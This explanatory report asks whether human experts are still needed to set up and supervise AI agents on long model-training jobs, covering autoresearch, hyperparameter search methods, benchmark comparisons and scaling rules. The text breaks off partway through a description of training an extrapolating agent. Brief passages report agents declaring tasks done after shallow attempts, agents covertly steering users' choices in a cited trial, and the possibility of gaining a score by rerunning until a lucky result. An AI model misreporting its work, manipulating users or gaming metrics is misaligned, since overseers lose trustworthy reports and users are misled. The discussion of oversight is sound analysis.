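# Whether human expertise is still needed to configure and supervise AI agents on long training and work jobs

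## What the question asks, and what a long training job involves

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task over many steps, without a person approving each one. Companies and researchers now give agents long jobs, which take hours or days, and many of these involve developing new AI models. In those jobs, an agent edits the training code, picks the settings, launches the runs and writes up the results. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Expertise here means knowing the task well enough to frame it precisely and recognise a wrong result. Whether those people need it depends on the job and on what "need" means.

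### A job that runs overnight

An engineer has one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most AI models train, and a script that trains a small language model of about 50 million parameters. Before going home, the engineer writes a page of instructions and starts an agent. The agent changes one thing in the script, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved and undoes it if not, then tries another. At about twelve runs an hour, it finishes roughly a hundred by morning. These details follow the defaults of autoresearch, an open-source project that the codebase guide *Autoresearch* explains.

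Somebody or something has to settle each of the following.

| Decision | In the overnight job | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ten files out of several thousand in a public text collection | Engineer |
| Vocabulary | 8,192 text pieces that the model can read and write | Engineer |
| Measure of success | Validation loss, in bits per byte | Engineer |
| Budget | One GPU, five minutes per run | Engineer |
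| Search space | Anything in one file, but not the data or the scoring code | Engineer |
| Model design | Number of layers, pattern of attention | Agent |
| Hyperparameters | Learning rate, batch size and others | Agent |
| What to try next, what to drop | After every run | Agent |
| Abandoning a failed run | The script halts if the loss passes 100 | Fixed rule |
| Ending the job | The loop has no end of its own | Engineer |
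| Accepting the result | The next morning | Engineer |

Validation loss is the model's prediction error on text held back from training, and lower is better. Dividing it by the number of bytes in the text keeps comparisons fair when the vocabulary changes, since a model that splits text into longer pieces makes fewer but harder predictions.

Most of the engineer's entries are planning decisions, which settle what to do and what counts as done. The agent's entries are execution decisions, about how to do it. There are far more execution decisions, but one bad planning decision spoils all hundred runs. If the engineer wants a model that answers customers in Spanish and the ten files are in English, the model will be useless even though the loss falls all night.

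*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, says a researcher should give the agent goals, metrics, constraints, approaches already tried and promising directions before starting an unattended loop of this kind. The researcher should also set standing rules, such as changing one variable per experiment and running quick sanity checks before full benchmarks. The guide warns that an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail. The guide says the set-up takes a couple of minutes, but it takes longer than that to learn which approaches have already failed.

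Software can do some of this planning too. *FARS* (2026) describes a research system that carries out whole studies, over hours or days, without human intervention. Current models tend to attempt a long task in a single pass, or to declare it complete after a shallow attempt. To work around this, a planning agent first surveys how related studies set up their experiments. It then turns the proposal into a contract of ordered steps, from configuring the environment through baseline and main experiments to the analysis. An automatic check verifies the contract's format, field names and order, but it cannot determine whether the contract names the right baselines.

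### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. At each step of training, the script has the model predict each next piece of a batch of text and measures the error, or loss. It then calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats until time runs out. The designer chooses other settings, called hyperparameters, which are not learned during training. The most delicate is usually the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step.

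A toy model with a single parameter *w* shows why. Let the loss be *w*², so that the best value of *w* is zero. The slope of the loss is 2*w*, and with a learning rate *η* each step gives

new *w* = *w* − *η* × 2*w* = (1 − 2*η*) × *w*.

If *w* starts at 10, a learning rate of 0.4 multiplies it by 0.2 at each step, so it goes to 2, 0.4 and then 0.08, which is close to the minimum at zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, the multiplier is 0.98, and *w* is still above 8 after ten steps. With 1.1, the multiplier is −1.2, so each step overshoots zero and lands further from it than the last. *w* goes to −12, 14.4 and then −17.3, and the loss grows without limit.

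A real model has millions or billions of parameters, and its loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. A learning rate large enough to make good progress along the flat directions overshoots along the steep ones. The steepness also changes during training, so designers commonly raise the rate at the start and lower it towards the end. Rules of thumb narrow the range of rates, and designers run trials to choose one within it.

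The two mistakes look different during training. A rate that is far too high makes the loss jump within minutes, and the script's fixed rule can stop the run without an expert. A rate that is too low produces a smooth, falling loss curve that looks healthy, but the model ends up worse than it could have been. Only a comparison with other runs, or a person who knows what loss such a model should reach, can reveal this.

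The result of one run is also a weak guide to the next, because hyperparameters interact. A larger batch gives a steadier estimate of which way to adjust the model's weights and often allows a higher learning rate, but it leaves time for fewer steps in five minutes. The best value of one setting therefore shifts when the agent changes another. Two runs with identical settings but different random starting values also end at slightly different losses. If the agent tried a hundred changes that had no effect, and these chance differences followed a bell curve, the best run would still come out about two and a half standard deviations better than the average. An engineer who accepts the night's best run without repeating it may therefore be adopting a change that doesn't help.

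Five-minute trials favour configurations that learn fast early, which may not be the best ones over five days. Because the limit is in minutes, a faster chip completes more steps, so a different configuration may come out best. For a run that takes weeks on thousands of chips, a hundred trials would be too expensive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring such runs as tricky work that relies on heuristics and on-the-fly interventions, and found little data on how well AI systems help with it.

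### The tasks a person might keep or hand over

The overnight job is only a small part of AI research. To cover the whole, the research organisation Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026. The title refers to O\*NET, the US government database of occupations and their tasks, whose entries Epoch AI found too broad for this purpose. One entry, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

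Epoch AI's list has six phases, which the website Envisioning gives as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In the overnight job they come out roughly as follows:

- **Decide:** whether a better small model is worth a night of computing, and what "better" means.
- **Design:** five-minute runs, a fixed score, one change at a time.
- **Build:** the edits to the script.
- **Run:** launching the experiments and noticing when one fails.
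- **Analyse:** working out whether a lower loss reflects a real improvement or a lucky start.
- **Communicate:** the write-up that the engineer reads over breakfast.

The engineer still makes the decisions and does most of the design, but has handed the building and running over to the agent. They share the analysis, or should. Each phase is much bigger at a large company, where the running phase alone includes monitoring training runs, maintaining computing clusters, and keeping the systems that serve finished models to users reliable.

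Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, makes corrections and approves the output. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. It is also hard to infer from them whether expertise is needed, because level 4 includes a supervisor by definition but doesn't specify how much that supervisor has to know.

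Level 4 has quickly become common. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its agents led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and that no part of the work it measured was fully autonomous. This estimate is more informative than a count of agent hours, such as OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday, because agents can do a large volume of work while people still make every important choice.

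*ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, includes ratings of AI's role in eleven kinds of task. Nine core contributors each rated the tasks on the team's own five-level scale. By consensus, they put experimentation and monitoring at level 4, along with deployment engineering. They put model architecture and the design of learning algorithms at level 2, where AI follows procedures that people specify, and no contributor rated either above 3. These ratings are nine people's opinions of one project, and they seem at odds with the overnight job, in which the agent changes the model's architecture as freely as anything else. The most likely explanation is that a five-minute run is enough to tell good designs from bad in a toy model, while testing a design for a full-sized model may take weeks.

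### Three meanings of "necessary"

Saying that an expert is needed can mean that no agent can do the task, or that an agent could do it but an expert still adds more than the expert costs. It can also mean that someone must be able to explain how the result came about and take responsibility if it does harm. People who disagree about whether expertise is needed can easily be using different meanings.

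In the overnight job, the agent is able enough that there is little need for an expert. It can choose the learning rates, and it would also choose the data and the measure of success if the engineer asked. Someone has to want a better model, but that person doesn't need any expertise to want one.

The answer is more mixed when we consider cost. Suppose the GPU rents for $3 an hour and the engineer's time costs $100 an hour. Having the engineer stay up to watch an eight-hour run would cost $800 to protect $24 of computing. Spending $25 on fifteen minutes of thought about data and scoring is easier to justify, because a wasted night would also waste the following morning. If a training run costs $1 million, expert attention that removes a 1% chance of losing the whole sum is worth $10,000, or a hundred hours of the engineer's time.

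Who, if anyone, must answer for the model depends on how it will be used. Nobody has to if the engineer deletes it, but a hospital that plans to sort patients' messages with it will want a person who can explain what text it learned from and what its score measures, however good the agent was. Companies similarly reserve some decisions for people. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

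A signature alone may mean little, though. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, and they count expertise as part of the capacity to do so. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. The trial shows how little a formal right to decide can guarantee, although it does not show that experts would have done better.

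### The argument for expertise, in four premises

The case for keeping an expert on a long job is at its most testable as an argument about cost. It has four premises:

1. Some decisions in the job cannot be scored automatically or retried cheaply.
2. Agents make these decisions worse than experts do.
3. Only someone who knows the domain catches the resulting errors.
4. The errors cost more than the supervisor.

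If all four hold for a decision, an expert should stay on it. If one fails, the argument fails for that decision, though it may still hold for others in the same job. For example, it fails for the overnight model's learning rate, because there is a score to judge it by and a retry takes five minutes. It still applies to the choice of validation loss as the score, because the engineer can't tell from the script's output whether that was the right measure.

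A survey in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by who or what evaluates the result, and one group consists of tasks that a program can verify. High scores on those tasks are good evidence of how well agents make decisions like setting a learning rate, but much weaker evidence of how well they choose what to measure.

Showing that agents make worse decisions than experts requires comparing the two, not just finding agents' mistakes, because experts also choose bad data and pursue poor ideas. Arguments for a lasting human advantage often appeal to tacit knowledge, which people use but can't write down. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper about social science, sorts research tasks by how much tacit knowledge they require. Running regressions requires little and is easy to automate, while framing a new question requires a great deal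 and involves judgment that the paper calls "irreducibly human". This sorting implies a prediction about how agents will perform, which can only be confirmed by comparing them directly with experts.

The same paper describes the drafting of papers and proposals as a "dangerous middle zone", where the output looks good and the mistakes are subtle enough that finding them takes an expert. But a second agent or a better automatic test might find them too, in which case the job needs a check but not necessarily an expert. Chan and colleagues write that automated tools could oversee research better or more cheaply than people, but also that researchers who no longer do the hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge needed to find errors.

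If agents came to match experts at every decision, the argument would fail, but a hospital could still insist on a person who understands its model. Responsibility for a result therefore needs to be considered separately from the four premises. The following sections test the premises against experiments, usage records and costs. They begin with hyperparameters, where the case for an expert looks weakest because an agent can try a hundred settings in a night.

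## Choosing hyperparameters when trials are cheap

People who train models for a living learn roughly which learning rate suits which batch size, and can often guess why a loss curve has gone flat. But when a trial takes five minutes and produces a single score, running a few hundred trials may replace that intuition. Search algorithms chose hyperparameters this way long before agents could, so a fair test compares an agent with these algorithms as well as with an expert.

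### How a search algorithm picks the next trial

A search algorithm needs a search space, which is a list of hyperparameters with a range of allowed values for each. The algorithm proposes a configuration from that space, receives a score for it and proposes another. Algorithms differ in how they use the earlier scores.

Random search draws each hyperparameter's value at random from a set range. It usually draws learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so that it tries about as many values between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. If 5% of the configurations in the space are good enough, the chance that *n* trials all miss them is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% after about sixty trials, or five hours of five-minute runs. Finding one of the best 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials, or ten days.

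The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) looks for regions where good results are more common than bad ones. It works as follows:

1. Run some random trials, say twenty.
2. Sort them by score and split them into a good group, say the best five, and the other fifteen.
3. For each hyperparameter, place a small bell curve on every value in the good group and add the curves up. The sum, *l*(*x*), is high where good trials cluster. Do the same for the other group to get *g*(*x*).
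4. Draw some candidates from *l* and run the one with the highest ratio *l*(*x*)/*g*(*x*).
5. Add the result to the record and return to step 2.

Suppose three of the five good trials used a learning rate near 0.02, and only one of the other fifteen did. The ratio is roughly (3/5) ÷ (1/15) = 9. If one good trial and six of the other fifteen used a rate near 0.1, the ratio for that rate is (1/5) ÷ (6/15) = 0.5, so TPE tries again near 0.02. "Tree-structured" refers to settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value, such as the width of a fourth layer, which exists only if the network has at least four layers. In its simplest version, TPE treats each hyperparameter separately and can miss combinations, such as a high learning rate that works only with a large batch.

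CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) handles combinations better. It keeps a cloud of probability over the search space, which three quantities describe: the centre *μ*, which is itself a configuration; the step size *σ*, which sets how widely the cloud spreads; and the covariance matrix *C*, which sets its shape. Each new trial is

*x* = *μ* + *σz*,

where *z* is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution with covariance *C*. After a group of perhaps ten trials, CMA-ES ranks them and moves the centre towards the best ones. It then stretches the cloud along the directions that led to better scores. If high learning rates did well together with large batches, the cloud becomes a long diagonal, and later trials tend to raise or lower both settings at once. The step size grows when successive moves of the centre point the same way, and shrinks when they cancel out.

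None of these algorithms contains any knowledge of neural networks, so they would behave the same if the learning rate had a different name. An expert, or a language model trained on thousands of papers about training neural networks, could in principle do better by using knowledge of what each hyperparameter does.

### An agent in place of the algorithm

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, the project behind the overnight job. Its agent edits one script, tests each change in a five-minute run, and keeps or reverts the change according to the score.

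Karpathy left an agent running for two days on a small language model. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, which together cut a larger model's training time by 11% (Kahn, 2026, *'The Karpathy Loop'*). *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026), a blog summary of Karpathy's post, reports that the small model had 12 layers and the larger one 24, and that the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. It also lists problems the agent found: a missing multiplier that left the model's attention too diffuse, parameters with no regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme values), an attention window that was too narrow, and some poorly chosen optimiser settings.

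Karpathy had about twenty years' experience of this work and had already tuned the code by hand, yet the agent still improved it. This is evidence against the premise that agents make such decisions worse than experts do, although it is one case, and the agent had two days of uninterrupted trials. About 97% of its ideas failed. A researcher with that record would be a poor guide to a month-long training run, but here each wrong guess wasted only five minutes. The changes also improved the larger model, which they probably would not have done if they had merely been lucky on the small one.

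The agent's improvements were ordinary, as Karpathy acknowledged, and people had recently achieved more by changing the training data, which the rules of autoresearch forbid the agent to do. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the project from which autoresearch takes its training script, has a leaderboard for the time needed to match GPT-2. On 4 March 2026, before the agent's changes, two contributors cut the record by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, by switching to a different collection of training text.

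Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search that large AI companies had used for years. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker than a language model that can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. One group of researchers compared the two approaches on Karpathy's task.

### Nine methods on the same task

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on the same small model of about 50 million parameters. The researchers ran each method with three random seeds, allowing five minutes per trial and 24 hours of GPU training time. A program extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's script, including the number of layers, two batch sizes, four learning rates and the attention pattern, and the researchers set the ranges by hand.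 A trial that ran out of GPU memory received a penalty score of 100, against about 0.99 for a normal run, to steer the methods away from such configurations.

Four of the methods were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts scores with a large set of decision trees. Four relied on a language model. Two of these were versions of LLAMBO, which uses the language model to predict how well candidate configurations will do. Another was an agent that chose values for the 14 hyperparameters directly, and the fourth was an agent that rewrote the training script freely, as in autoresearch. The ninth, Centaur, was a hybrid. The main experiments used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and some additional experiments used stronger models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

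| Method | Best bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code editing, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editing, Qwen | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, version true to the original | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
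| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, adapted version | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to the 14 hyperparameters, Qwen | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

All the methods started from Karpathy's configuration, which scored about 0.991, and even random search improved on it. TPE improved the score by about 0.014 and the best hybrid by about 0.017. Ferreira and colleagues did not include a human tuner with the same 24 hours, so Karpathy's configuration is the closest thing to an expert's result in the comparison. An expert who could also run 300 trials would presumably have improved on it too.

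Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing does worse than the best classical methods even with Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 and TPE are effectively tied. The gap between them is 0.0002, about a tenth of its standard error with three seeds each. The comparison leaves out the time and cost of running the language model. TPE is more practical because it is free and runs on a laptop processor while the GPU trains.

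The memory failures show how much each method learned from its earlier trials. LLAMBO had access to the whole history of trials, yet it ran out of memory about as often as random search. TPE and CMA-ES soon moved away from configurations that were too large. The table only loosely supports Ferreira and colleagues' claim that avoiding these failures matters more than trying varied configurations. SMAC failed on 36% of trials and still finished close to TPE, while the agent limited to the 14 hyperparameters almost never failed and came last. That agent made tiny changes around the starting point, with an average step about a seventh the size of TPE's. Lost time also explains little of the difference between methods, since a failed trial ended within thirty seconds. Random search still completed about 250 usable runs, compared with about 280 for TPE, but its runs were in worse parts of the search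 space.

Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial, but in about 30% of trials the language model receives the proposal before the trial runs. Its prompt also contains *μ*, *σ* and *C*, the five best configurations so far and the last twenty trials. The language model can accept or replace the proposal, and in practice it nearly always replaced it. CMA-ES then updates *μ*, *σ* and *C* from the result, even if the language model chose the configuration. Ferreira and colleagues picked CMA-ES because its state is easy to write out as text.

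In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 sequences, 133,143 tokens per step and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed the first two numbers to 64 and 131,072, because powers of two suit the hardware, and switched to short-range attention, which saves memory. The new configuration, which also had a higher learning rate for one group of parameters, became the best so far in that run.

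This is the sort of knowledge an expert would contribute, but a small language model, used sparingly, was enough to supply it. With a language model of 0.8 billion parameters, Centaur scored 0.9766, or 0.9744 when the language model intervened on 10% of trials. When the 27-billion-parameter model took over 80% of trials, the score worsened to 0.9902. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the language model's proposals made up 32% of trials but produced only 25% of the new records. Their main benefit may have been consistency, as results varied much less between seeds than with CMA-ES alone.

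### Newer agents and wider search spaces

Three seeds on one 50-million-parameter model are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and later results for hybrids are mixed. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a hybrid that gives an agent more control over a classical optimiser. The agent can request suggestions from the optimiser, inspect its predictions, narrow the ranges and make the final choice of each trial. With Claude Opus 4.8, this hybrid finished slightly ahead of Ax, a standard classical tool, on three hyperparameter tasks with ten seeds each. Centaur did badly on the same tasks, and on two of them it finished behind a method that spreads its trials evenly over the search space. Centaur's lead on Karpathy's task therefore may not carry over to other tasks.

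The agent's main advantage over Ax was a faster start, which came from a written description of the task. When Brunzema and colleagues withheld the description, the agent improved at about the same rate as Ax. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) traces a language model's apparent head start on tabular data to the default configuration it started with. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points. Classical search given the same default matched the model within a few trials and then overtook it.

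In these results, someone had already defined the search space. Agents do much better when they can redesign the model. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found this with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both much stronger than the models in the original comparison. The study adapted Karpathy's task to nine efficiency goals, such as the smallest model or the shortest training time that achieves a loss below 1.05 bits per byte. Each search had 100 experiments. TPE, limited to a preset list of hyperparameters, came last of the seven methods tested with Opus 5.

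When the goal was the smallest model, TPE cut the parameter count from 50.3 million to 26.4 million, while the best agent cut it to 13.2 million. One design that agents found stores a single block of layers and applies it eight times, with separately learned scaling factors at each depth. TPE couldn't find that design because no setting of the hyperparameters on its list produces it. The comparison shows how much the search space can limit the result, though it uses one seed and does not repeat the original contest for the lowest loss. A simple agent that tried one change at a time, much like Karpathy's, ranked second with both language models, ahead of several more complex systems.

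However, agents that are free to edit the code do not always produce new designs. *MLGym*, an earlier benchmark for research agents, found that leading models mostly tuned hyperparameters. *AutoScientists* (2026) lists the changes that a team of agents accepted while working on Karpathy's script, and many are new values for existing settings. Halving the batch size alone lowered the loss from 0.9948 to 0.9857, and removing one of the eight layers later lowered it further. Batch size and number of layers are both among the 14 settings that TPE could adjust.

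### Do agents search designs or only adjust numbers?

Li (2026) examined this question in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, using 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Over 27 days, two agents running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose among six backbones (pretrained models that turn video frames into numbers), five ways of combining the frames over time, and many training settings. The discrete choices alone allowed 108,000 combinations.

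Li grouped the experiments by architecture and found that differences between the groups accounted for 94% of the variation in scores. Li takes this as evidence that the agents searched for designs rather than tuning numbers. The share fell to 50% when Li sampled the same number of experiments from each architecture.

Neither figure measures what the agents were good at. A high share means that architecture mattered on this task, which would also be true if the configurations had been picked at random. Li tested 31 random configurations on a second collision dataset, with no agent, and architecture still explained 75% of the variation.

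A direct comparison with random search provides better evidence. After fifty experiments, the agents' best configuration had an average precision (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for fresh random configurations. But Li also gives 0.9245 as the best result of the whole campaign, which is hard to reconcile with either number, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain. The agents spent the first ten days on backbones made for still images before trying the one made for video, which then accounted for all of the top 100 results. A video specialist might well have started with the video backbone.

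The campaign's errors are better evidence about expertise than its scores. When an experiment crashed, a language model read the error message and proposed a repair, and 52 of 64 repairs worked the first time. Other faults produced no error message. The evaluation code used the wrong data split, which contaminated the test set for 8,730 experiments. The training code ignored the agents' choice of loss function and always averaged over the frames, even when the configuration specified another method. Silent faults like these affected about 8,975 experiments before people found and fixed them, and the best score jumped after each fix.

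The agents had been proposing settings that had no effect and drawing conclusions from the results. An expert who knew that changing the loss function should change the score would have had reason to be suspicious. An automatic test that checks whether each setting reaches the code could also have caught the fault, and Li recommends building such tests. In this campaign, though, a person had to suspect the software before anyone looked for the fault.

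### When there are only five trials

TPE and CMA-ES need dozens of trial results before they can make much use of them. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with far fewer, on 30 tasks from published machine-learning projects in seven areas, including computer vision, time series and reinforcement learning. An agent saw the configuration, scores and logs of a baseline run, then had five attempts to improve on it. In most tests, each attempt used about a tenth of the original training budget.

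The score for each task is

(final result − baseline) ÷ (reference result − baseline),

where the reference is the performance that the original project reported. Zero means no improvement and 1 means that the agent matched the reference. Huai and colleagues cap the score at −1 and 1 to limit the effect of extreme tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305. Random search averaged −0.034 and TPE −0.113, which reverses the order in Ferreira and colleagues' contest. The most likely reason is the small number of trials. After five results, TPE has almost no data for estimating where good configurations lie, while a language model can use what it learned in training about similar projects. The agents also received the logs and a description of the task, which the classical methods did not.

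The scoring rule also favours agents, because it counts the fifth configuration even if an earlier one was better. A random search ordinarily keeps its best result, but here it was scored on its last draw. Huai and colleagues also ran the commercial agents only once, and changing the software around Sonnet 4.6 lowered its average from 0.407 to 0.332, so small gaps between agents are weak evidence that one is better.

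Huai and colleagues conclude that agents still have trouble refining a configuration over several steps and diagnosing complex logs. The evidence is clearer for refinement. Even Sonnet 4.6 ended at or below the baseline on 7 of the 30 tasks, and some other agents found an improvement and later lost it. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had their highest averages at the fifth attempt, which suggests that stronger models are better at keeping their gains. To test the value of feedback, Huai and colleagues hid the results of each attempt from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and its average fell from 0.148 to 0.052. The test removed scores and logs together, so it doesn't show how much of the logs the model understood.

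An expert's experience is plausibly more useful with five trials than with five hundred, but so is what a language model has learned from text. AgentHPOBench has no human participants, so it can't show which is the better guide. It does show that search alone is a poor choice when a job allows few trials.

### What people still set

In the experiments where trials took little compute, people supplied a starting script, set the ranges, chose the score and fixed the time limit before the search began.

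The starting script contains a lot of expertise. In nanochat, a user chooses only the number of layers, and formulas in the code set the model's width, learning rate adjustments, training length and the other hyperparameters. Karpathy requires any proposed change to work at every depth, which may help explain why the agent's improvements carried over from 12 layers to 24. An agent given code like this starts close to a good answer, as the language model did on tabular data when it was given a good default.

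Ferreira and colleagues set wide search ranges, allowing between 4 and 24 layers and letting the main learning rate vary by a factor of 40. More than half of random search's configurations didn't fit in memory. Tighter ranges would have avoided many failures, but they might also have excluded the best configuration. An agent can take over some of this work. Brunzema and colleagues built one that sets up the search space from a written description and can narrow it as results arrive. An agent that edits code needs no ranges at all.

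Choosing the score is harder to delegate, because the search will improve the score at the expense of anything it doesn't measure. When Chen and colleagues relaxed their quality limit from 1.05 to 2.0 bits per byte in one test, the smallest acceptable model shrank from 18.9 million parameters to 0.7 million. The smaller model was far worse at predicting text. The search could not determine which limit was right, because that depends on what the model is for. If only the score counts, an agent can also do well by rerunning the same configuration until it gets a lucky result.

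The five-minute limit favours configurations that suit short runs. Several of the improvements in *AutoScientists* work by fitting more training steps into that time. For example, removing a layer made the model 8% smaller and allowed 14% more steps.

Making these decisions well takes expertise, but an expert doesn't necessarily have to make them every time. Karpathy made them once, and anyone can download the result. According to Kahn, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, pointed autoresearch at a model trained on company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments overnight. Some of the knowledge needed to adapt the set-up can also be written down. The notes in *Autoresearch* include advice for people with smaller computers, such as using simpler training text, a smaller vocabulary and fewer layers, and suggest pasting the advice into a coding agent. An engineer who does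 this still relies on an expert's knowledge, but doesn't need to be an expert or hire one.

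## Configuring and watching runs too costly to repeat

Trial and error works when each run takes five minutes, but a company that trains a large model for weeks may be able to pay for only one run. Someone then has to infer the settings from smaller runs and notice problems while there is still time to fix them. Models much smaller than the largest ones also present this difficulty. *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single run takes hundreds of GPU hours once a model has 7 billion parameters or trains on 20 billion tokens (pieces of text), so a team can afford only a few attempts.

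### Inferring settings from smaller models

One established method is to fit a formula called a scaling law to many small runs and extend it to a larger one. Researchers train models of several sizes, find the best learning rate for each and plot the results on logarithmic axes, where the points often lie near a straight line. Suppose the best rate halves each time the model becomes four times larger, giving the line a slope of −0.5. For a model 64 times larger than a tested one, the line predicts a rate 8 times lower. If the true slope is −0.4, the rate should be only 5.3 times lower, so the predicted rate is about a third too low.

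The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes one such formula, the Step Law, which gives the best learning rate and batch size for a given number of parameters and training tokens. Its developers based it on more than 3,700 models they trained from scratch.

Another approach is to change how the model scales so that the best setting stays the same at every size. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) did this with a set of rules called the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. Without such rules, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted about tenfold as the number of units in each layer grew from 256 to 8,192.

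A small network shows why. Let it have one hidden layer of width *n*, with incoming weights *U* and outgoing weights *V*, so that its output for an input *x* is

(*V*₁*U*₁ + … + *V*ₙ*U*ₙ) × *x*.

A training step with learning rate *η* moves each *V*ᵢ by *ηθU*ᵢ, where *θ* depends on the error. These moves change the output by

*ηθ*(*U*₁² + … + *U*ₙ²) × *x*.

If each *U*ᵢ is a random number with variance 1, the sum in brackets is about *n*. The same learning rate therefore moves the output 32 times as far at width 8,192 as at width 256. Dividing the learning rate for *V* by *n* cancels the growth.

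μP applies corrections of this kind to the learning rates and starting values of every layer. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the rate for hidden layers is inversely proportional to width. If 0.004 works best at width 256, μP sets 0.000125 at width 8,192, and nobody has to search again. With settings tuned on a model of 40 million parameters, *Tensor Programs V* beat the published results of a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning cost 7% as much as the full training run.

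Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, does not carry over so simply. *Tensor Programs V* lists it among the settings that μP does not transfer. With learning rate *η* and decay coefficient *λ*, each step removes a fraction *ηλ* of every parameter, so the effect of an update fades over roughly 1/(*ηλ*) steps. As a share of a run of *T* steps, that is

*τ* = 1/(*ηλT*).

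If the learning rate *η* is 0.001 and the weight decay *λ* is 0.1, updates fade over 10,000 steps. That is the full length of a 10,000-step trial but only a tenth of a 100,000-step production run. Using the same *λ* in the longer run would therefore make early updates fade far more by the end. Dividing *λ* by ten keeps *τ*, the fade time as a fraction of the run, the same. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, used small experiments to choose *τ* and calculated the production weight decay from it.

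The best settings can also depend on model size. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) tested constant weight decay with Muon, a newer training algorithm. At 162 million and 405 million parameters, every value tried was better than no decay. At 1.4 billion, only the two smallest values helped, and only slightly. An agent that ran a hundred trials on the smallest model could have confidently picked a value that was harmful for the largest.

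A schedule did transfer, however. Strong decay for the first 44% of training, followed by none, was the best schedule at 162 million parameters and also beat every constant value tested at 1.4 billion. Its whole advantage appeared after the decay stopped, so anyone who judged that run by its loss a third of the way through would have had no reason to keep it.

Even the rules for transferring learning rates need checking. *Beyond the Black Box* cites experiments confirming that μP works but is sensitive to details of the architecture. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) cites evidence that weight decay affects whether a learning rate transfers. The *K2-Horizon* team still ran sweeps on small models, choosing among nine learning rates for each combination of model and batch size. Halving the batch size in these models lowered the final loss by 3% to 5%. An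 engineer can apply the transfer rules without deriving them, but has to know when a new design might break them.

### Training an agent to extrapolate

Guo and colleagues tried to teach an agent to make these inferences itself. They assembled a table of finished experiments, which represent more than a million GPU hours, covering four kinds of decision: model architecture, learning rate and batch size in initial training, settings for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the mix of data for fine-tuning. When the agent proposes a configuration, the table returns the recorded result within a second. The agents were small open-weight models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and their training went as follows:

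1. The agent sees the best configurations from small runs and has up to five attempts to find a good one for a medium-sized run.
2. The researchers collect twenty tries at each problem and keep those that found the best configuration. If none did, they cut the closest try short, show a language model the answer and have it write the remaining steps. The agent learns to imitate these records.
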